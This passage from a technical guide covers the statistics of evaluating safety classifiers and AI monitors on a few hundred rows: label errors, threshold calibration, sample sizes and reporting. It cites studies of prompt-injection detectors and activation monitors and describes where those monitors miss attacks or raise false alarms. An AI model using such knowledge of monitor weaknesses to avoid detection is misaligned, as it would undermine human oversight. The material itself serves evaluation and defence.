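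The AUROC falls from 0.950 to about 0.938. The three rows can reverse at most 297 of the 20,000 pairs, so they can't lower the AUROC by more than 0.015. The fall is about one standard error for the AUROC and about two for the TPR.

Mislabelled examples won't always score this high. The next table gives the values that an unlimited sample would produce if they scored like any other harmful example. It also includes a perfect classifier, which scores every harmful example above every benign one.

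| Harmful share of rows labelled benign | Running example, TPR at 1% FPR | Running example, AUROC | Perfect classifier, TPR at 1% FPR | Perfect classifier, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.950 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 0.5% | 46% | 0.948 | 100% | 0.998 |
| 1.5% | 38% | 0.943 | 67% | 0.993 |
| 3% | 28% | 0.937 | 33% | 0.985 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.905 | 10% | 0.950 |

An error share of 1.5% is three mislabelled rows in 200. At that share, more than half of the running example's apparent false alarms are correct detections, and a perfect classifier seems to miss a third of harmful examples. At 10%, the TPR no longer distinguishes the two classifiers, although their AUROCs still differ.

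Mislabelled examples will move the threshold less if they are borderline cases that the classifier also scores low. Noonan points out that how far a threshold moves depends on how the errors relate to the scores, not only on the overall error rate.

The opposite mistake, labelling a benign example as positive, usually causes less error. If three of the 100 positives are really benign and score low, the reported TPR falls by at most about three points.

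### How common label errors are

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Safety labels may be less reliable, since people disagree about what is harmful. Studies of safety data report very different error rates, mainly because they selected examples for review in different ways.

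*Paved with True Intents* (2026) had six annotators relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a popular training set for safety classifiers, and kept 1,724 of their annotations. The label changed for 27.5% of the prompts: 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. The prompts were deliberately difficult ones that three trained classifiers together had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful, so the share of labels that would change across the whole dataset is probably much lower.

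*CourtGuard* (2026) reports an audit of cases where its own model had flagged content despite the benchmark's label. Reviewers overturned 14.67% of the audited labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat. By contrast, reviewers for *ATBench* (2026), a set of recorded agent tasks, checked the entire release and changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts, one of them from safe to unsafe. Other checks had already filtered this dataset.

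Even a low rate of label errors can matter if they are concentrated among the highest-scoring examples. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes eight of a detector's false positives. One was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's control system, which the dataset had labelled benign. Another was a request for sexually explicit fiction, which the dataset's labels weren't designed to cover. The paper notes that two anomalies in eight don't give an error rate, but in a test set with 200 negatives, two such examples could account for all the false positives allowed at a 1% rate.

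Automatic labelling can cause these errors systematically. An evaluator might label an agent's tool outputs by searching them for the attacker's text. Liu found that this search can miss attacks in AgentDojo because the software rewraps long text when it prints an output. Liu instead compared each output with a clean run. When rows inherit labels from an original prompt, as in *PIDS-Bench*, one wrong label can spread to every paraphrase.

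### Auditing labels without favouring the classifier

The highest-scoring negatives set the threshold, so it makes sense to recheck their labels. But a reviewer who knows that these examples are the classifier's false alarms may be too willing to accept that they are harmful. In the draw used earlier, wrongly deleting the top two negatives as harmful would leave 198 negatives and one permitted false alarm, and would raise the reported TPR from 52% to 60%.

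Reviewing only the classifier's apparent errors is also one-sided, even if every correction is right. A benign row wrongly labelled harmful may score high and count as a detection, and nobody will check it because the classifier appears to have succeeded. *CourtGuard* required all three auditors to agree before changing a label, but they were judging whether *CourtGuard*'s own reasoning was correct. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) and *GLiGuard* (2026) also reviewed their own classifiers' errors and concluded that many were the benchmarks' mistakes. They may well be right, but corrections found this way can only improve the classifier's results.

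With 300 rows, the evaluator can have someone review them all. The annotators in *Paved with True Intents* took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including the time to write a sentence about the user's intent. At that speed, one person could review the running example's 300 rows in under five hours. The annotators saw only the prompt, not the original label or other people's answers. An audit of a classifier should also hide the classifier's scores and shuffle the rows so that reviewers can't infer anything from their order.

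For a larger test set, the evaluator can review every row above a chosen score, whatever its label, along with a random sample of the rest. The chosen score should be well below the 1% threshold, so that the threshold can move down without reaching unchecked rows. If the evaluation compares several classifiers, the review should include the top rows from each. Otherwise the corrections will favour the classifier whose scores were used to select the rows.

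If reviewers find harmful rows among the high-scoring negatives, the evaluator should remove them from the negatives but not add them to the positives. They were reviewed because they scored high, so adding them would inflate the TPR. This problem doesn't arise when reviewers have checked every row.

Some rows will remain ambiguous. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators who labelled the same prompt agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An evaluator can calculate the TPR once with the disputed rows counted as benign and once without them, and publish both figures alongside the result under the original labels.

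### A valid threshold on the wrong cases

An upper limit on the FPR calculated from independent negatives can be too low if the test cases differ from those negatives, as in Gao's AgentDojo test. For the 10% threshold, the rank rule gave an upper limit of 8.9% on the true FPR at 95% confidence, but the activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 negative test cases (18.7%).

Gao calculated that if the test cases had come from the same source as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. This calculation allows for bad luck in choosing the threshold, so such bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The calibration and test sets used different user tasks. A text-only monitor and one that combined text and activations both had an FPR of 20.0% on the same cases, so the problem was not limited to activation monitors.

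Gao doesn't identify the cause, but the results show how the mix of cases can affect the FPR. At the stricter 5% threshold, the text monitor raised two false alarms in the 75 cases. Both came from the 14 cases set in the messaging app Slack, so the FPR was 14.3% for those cases and 2.7% overall. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate a rate for Slack, but if the difference is real, a company whose agents work mainly in Slack would have an FPR far above the overall rate.

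The format of the text can matter even more. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of benign tool outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench. Another detector, Qualifire Sentinel, flagged 18.2% of ordinary text but only 0.9% of AgentDojo's outputs. The flagged tool outputs contained no instructions; one confirmed a password change. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, leaving only the values, cut the FPR of a third detector, PIGuard, from 20.0% to 6.7%.

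Benign examples of the right general kind were more informative. Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise many on the other (rank correlation 0.67). Both benchmarks are simulations, though, and Liu expects real tool outputs to be messier.

### Setting the threshold on a large benign pool

Harmful examples are often scarce, but a developer may have plenty of ordinary messages and can set the threshold on a large pool of them, then use the small labelled set to measure the TPR. With 10,000 negatives from the right source, the running example's standard error for the TPR at 1% FPR would fall from 11.7 to 5.2 percentage points. Almost all of the remaining error comes from having only 100 positives.

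The developer may not need to label the whole pool. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, the pool contains about one harmful message. If the harmful share is 1% or more, the pool has the same problem as a badly labelled test set and needs filtering before use.

A threshold set on a large benign pool can still give a different FPR on messages from another source. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set thresholds for seven monitors on 10,000 benign messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. With a pool that large, the true FPR on fresh WildChat messages should be between 0.8% and 1.2%. Karne then applied the same filters to another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the WildChat thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of its messages.

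Karne also reset each threshold to flag 1% of the LMSYS messages, which made all the thresholds stricter. One probe caught 85 of 344 harmful requests at its WildChat threshold and 16 at its LMSYS threshold. Only the benign messages used to set the threshold had changed.

Neither collection is correct in general. English prompts made up 46% of the WildChat pool and 79% of the LMSYS pool, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers where someone had removed personal information. A developer whose traffic resembles neither pool would get a precise threshold from each but could not tell which to use.

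Kaur points out that measuring the rate of harmful output in one source places no limit on the rate in another unless some assumption links the two. The same is true of false alarms. More WildChat messages would have narrowed the range of 0.8% to 1.2%, but they wouldn't have brought the threshold any closer to the right one for LMSYS.

A few hundred benign examples from the system's own traffic can be used to check a threshold that was set on other data. If the intended FPR is 1% and the threshold achieves it on this traffic, 200 independent negatives will produce six or more false alarms only 1.6% of the time, so six or more would be good evidence that the true FPR is higher. This check would detect a true FPR of 3.6% about 73% of the time, but a true FPR of 2% only 21% of the time. A developer who sees two or three false alarms can therefore rule out an FPR far above 1%, but not an FPR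 of 2%.

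## Planning and reporting an evaluation of a few hundred rows

### How many negatives and positives

The number of negatives an evaluation needs depends on how precisely the evaluator wants to know the FPR. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a simple planning rule:

n0 ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

Here p is the FPR and r is the acceptable error as a fraction of p. Under the normal approximation, the 95% margin of error on an estimated FPR is about 2√(p/n0). Setting this equal to r × p and solving for n0 gives the formula.

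| FPR | Negatives to know it within half its value | Within a quarter | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 640 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |

The precision depends only on the expected number of false alarms, n0 × p. The margin is 50% of the FPR when 16 false alarms are expected and 25% when 64 are. In the running example, only two are expected, so the formula gives a margin of 141%. This puts the lower limit below zero, so the approximation fails and the evaluator needs an exact interval.

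Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, did a similar calculation for malware detectors, which typically have FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1%. They concluded that a proper test needs about a million benign files. They also found that in small tests the estimated FPR is right on average but more likely to be too low than too high. With 200 negatives and a true FPR of 1% at a fixed threshold, an evaluator would see fewer than two false alarms 40% of the time and more than two 32% of the time.

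Showing that one classifier has a lower FPR than another takes more data. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of harmful outputs has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The same arithmetic applies to the FPRs of two classifiers with fixed thresholds and separate test sets.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) set a target of 100 positives. They tested scanners, language models that read records of AI agents' test runs and look for flaws in the tests. With 100 verified positives, the 95% margin of error on a scanner's sensitivity is at most about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin would take 400 positives.

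Even 100 positives were hard to find. The final test had between 10 and 62 verified positives for each type of flaw. For the type with 10, the better of the two scanners had an estimated sensitivity of 74%, with an interval of 42% to 100%.

The 10-point margin applies to a scanner with a fixed flagging rule. If the evaluator instead uses 200 negatives to set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, as in the running example, the margin on the TPR is about 23 points.

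### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator who can afford only 300 rows has to decide how many should be positive. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy*, derived the ratio that gives the most precise TPR at a chosen FPR. In terms of negatives per positive, it is

n0/n1 = R′(t) × √(t(1 − t)) / √(R(1 − R))

where t is the FPR, R is the TPR and R′(t) is the slope of the ROC curve, as in the variance formula for the TPR. In the running example, this is 15 × 0.0995/0.5, or about three negatives per positive.

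| Positives | Negatives | Standard error of TPR at 1% FPR | Standard error of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 15.3 points | 0.012 |
| 150 | 150 | 12.8 points | 0.011 |
| 100 | 200 | 11.7 points | 0.012 |
| 75 | 225 | 11.5 points | 0.013 |
| 50 | 250 | 11.8 points | 0.015 |

The best split improves on the running example by only 0.2 points, so calculating the ratio exactly gains little. Having too few negatives is a bigger problem. AUROC is most precise with equal numbers of positives and negatives. *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials* (Dong, Tang and Rosenberger, 2012) found that a ratio close to one was also best for comparing two AUROCs when scores are normally distributed.

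A much smaller standard error requires many more rows. At three negatives per positive, a standard error of 5 points takes about 1,600 rows and one of 3 points takes about 4,400. Looser FPR limits are cheaper to measure:

| FPR limit | Best number of negatives per positive | Total rows for a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 630 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1,350 |
| 1% | 3.0 | 4,400 |
| 0.1% | 6.7 | 11,500 |

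Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the TPR is above some minimum. Suppose the minimum is 40% at a 1% FPR and the true TPR is 50%. For an 80% chance that a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit exceeds 40%, the standard error has to be about 4 percentage points, which takes about 2,450 rows.

These calculations require the slope of the ROC curve, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing. Dong and colleagues suggest starting with a guess, collecting part of the data, and then recalculating the ratio. They illustrate this with a trial that compared two blood markers in 135 cancer patients and 218 other patients. Estimates from 60 patients in each group suggested a ratio of 1.53 cancer patients to 1 other patient. With that ratio, the trial could have had the same chance of detecting a difference in AUROC with 292 patients instead of 353.

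A pilot with 60 negatives would not help estimate the slope of the ROC curve at a 1% FPR, because it would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The evaluator can instead assume a model for the scores and check that the plan still works if the slope is, say, half or twice as steep as the model implies.

Software defaults need checking too. The R function for calculating the ratio in Izmirlian's *cc.ROC* assumes a slope of 1 unless the user enters another value. With that slope, Janes and Pepe's formula would give the running example five positives for every negative. Only 50 of the 300 rows would be benign, so a single false alarm would exceed a 1% limit.

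### Why benign rows are usually the cheapest gain

Adding 800 negatives to the running example would reduce the standard error of the TPR at 1% FPR from 11.7 points to 6.9. Adding 800 positives would reduce it only to 10.7, because the error in the threshold would remain.

Negatives are also easier to collect. Berlin points out that attacks change quickly and are hard to enumerate and label, while benign traffic is more plentiful and comparatively stable. Evaluators can often reuse existing data, as the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) does when it measures a safety monitor's false alarms on five benign datasets. Nobody had fully checked these datasets for unsafe content, so the report calls the results "apparent FPRs" and warns that they may be slightly too high. Reused data must also resemble the traffic the classifier will run on.

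If a positive costs c times as much as a negative, the best ratio of negatives to positives is √c times the best ratio at equal costs. With 100 positives and equal costs, the next row should be a positive once there are about 300 negatives. If a positive costs ten times as much as a negative, that switch comes at about 940 negatives.

Searching for positives can also supply the negatives, with no extra labelling. Mohl and colleagues estimate that finding 100 positives at a prevalence of 10% requires reviewing about 1,000 transcripts. That review also produces about 900 labelled negatives. In the running example, keeping them all would give a standard error of 7.0 points, compared with 11.7 when keeping only 200.

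To save reviewing time, Mohl and colleagues chose transcripts partly according to whether a scanner had flagged them. This finds more positives, but they tend to be ones that the scanners can detect. One scanner flagged 14 of 20 verified positives (70%) for flaws in how a test specifies its answer format. When the researchers corrected for the selection by weighting each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented, the scanner's estimated sensitivity fell to 25% (interval 13% to 51%). An evaluator who uses the classifier to find positives therefore has to record how likely each row was to be selected.

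### Claims that each sample size can support

Kaur proposes a "claims ladder" for red-team tests, which lists the sample size needed for each strength of claim about harmful outputs. The next table does the same for classifiers, by number of negatives. It assumes that the negatives are independent, correctly labelled and from the right source. The margins are for 95% intervals in the running example with 100 positives.

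| Negatives | Claims they can support | Claims that need more |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | AUROC with an interval; the number of positives caught at a stated number of false alarms; from 29 negatives, a true FPR below 10% | A true FPR below 5% |
| 60 to 299 | A true FPR below 5%; TPR at 10% FPR within about 8 to 12 points | A true FPR below 1% |
| 300 to 1,599 | A true FPR below 1%, at a strict enough threshold; TPR at 1% FPR within about 12 to 20 points | The true FPR of a 1% threshold within half its value |
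| 1,600 and more | The true FPR of a 1% threshold within about half its value; TPR at 1% FPR within about 12 points, or less with more positives | A true FPR below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 |

At 95% confidence, the exact minimum is 59 negatives for an FPR limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. The boundaries at 60 and 300 are these minimums rounded up.

Proving a 1% limit on the FPR with barely enough negatives means catching fewer positives. With 300 negatives, the threshold has to be the highest negative score, and the running example's classifier would catch only about 30% of positives on average, compared with 50% at a true FPR of 1%. With 1,000 negatives, the developer could allow four false alarms and would catch about 39%.

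Setting a minimum sample size before testing makes it harder to relax the standard afterwards. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao required at least 40 positive test cases. The AgentDojo test had 38, so Gao labelled it "support-insufficient".

Gao also distinguished three levels of claim. The lowest is that a model's activations contain information about the target. The middle level is that a monitor using those activations predicts the target better than one that sees only the visible text. The highest is that the monitor, with its threshold, is a valid alarm. AUROC was at least 0.87 in all four settings, but two settings reached only the lowest level and the other two reached the middle level.

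### A model report

Medical researchers have a standard checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, called STARD and available from the EQUATOR Network. It covers the intended sample size and how the researchers determined it, whether they set the cut-off beforehand, how test results were distributed in people with and without the condition, and how precise the estimates are. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for tests that use AI.

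Researchers may not follow a reporting checklist. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* examined 114 radiology studies from 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% gave the intended sample size, and fewer than 20% gave a table of test results against true diagnoses.

AI developers' reports can leave out basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. That result, in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, was harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the card didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could calculate a confidence interval for the share of prompts (0.33% to 3.09%) but not for the share of responses.

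For the running example, one paragraph is enough:

> The test set contained 100 harmful and 200 benign prompts. Each was written separately, so the independent unit is the prompt. Before testing, the evaluators decided to use the lowest threshold that flagged at most 1% of the benign prompts, and they chose it from the same 200. The resulting threshold flagged scores above 2.27, which included 2 of 200 benign prompts and 52 of 100 harmful ones. The TPR is 52%, with a 95% interval of 27% to 74% from a bootstrap that chose the threshold again in each resample. The true FPR of a threshold chosen this way falls between 0.3% and 3.6% in 95% of samples. The AUROC is 0.950, with a 95% interval of 0.920 to 0.969. The plot shows all 300 scores and labels the five highest benign ones (2.84, 2.61, 2.27, 2.09 and 1.98).

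If the prompts came from shared templates, the paragraph would also give the number of templates, and the bootstrap would resample templates. Kaur recommends publishing both the exact interval for the raw counts and one that accounts for related rows.

Readers who see the top benign scores may want to read the two prompts that caused false alarms. If the prompts are safe to publish, the evaluator can print them below the plot.

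Now suppose that a paper reports only "TPR at 1% FPR = 57%". This could mean 57 of 100 positives or 4 of 7. If the test set had 100 positives and 200 negatives, a better version would be:

> At the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 2 of 200 benign prompts, the classifier caught 57 of 100 harmful ones (approximate 95% interval 35% to 80%, including error in the threshold).

This interval comes from the variance formula, which assumes that the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread. A reader can calculate it from the published counts, but an evaluator who has the scores should use the bootstrap. The Wilson interval, which ignores the error in estimating the threshold, would be 47% to 66%.

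### Reporting detection at few false alarms

A developer could fairly object that leaving out the TPR at 1% FPR, even when there are only 200 negatives, hides the part of the ROC curve that matters most for deployment.

Gao's AgentDojo monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold set for a 5% FPR, which shows why leaving out TPR at low FPR would be a mistake. If those cases are independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the monitor's TPR at that threshold is about 8%. Thirty-eight positives are too few to measure a good monitor's TPR precisely, but they are enough to show that this one was nearly useless at that threshold.

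The evaluator can keep the information without implying too much precision by reporting counts at several thresholds. These are the results for the running example:

| False alarms among 200 negatives | Positives caught out of 100 | 95% range of the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.01% to 1.8% |
| 1 | 39 | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 2 | 52 | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 3 | 60 | 0.5% to 4.3% |

This table shows that the classifier catches a substantial share of positives with very few false alarms. It also works with fewer than 100 negatives, where a 1% false-positive limit would allow no false alarms.

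Readers may still compare the headline percentages and ignore the ranges, so the text has to state which comparisons the data can support. *LaRA* (2026), which presents a method for detecting whether a model has trained on test questions, uses evaluation sets of 30 positives and 30 negatives and warns readers not to treat small differences in TPR at 5% FPR as meaningful. It calculates intervals by choosing the threshold again in each of 10,000 resamples.

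*Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) tests a system in which a language model filters a scanner's alerts. The model removed 10 of 21 false alarms (48%, interval 19% to 76%). The paper calculates that detecting a ten-point improvement would take about 200 false alarms, and describes its results as directional evidence only.
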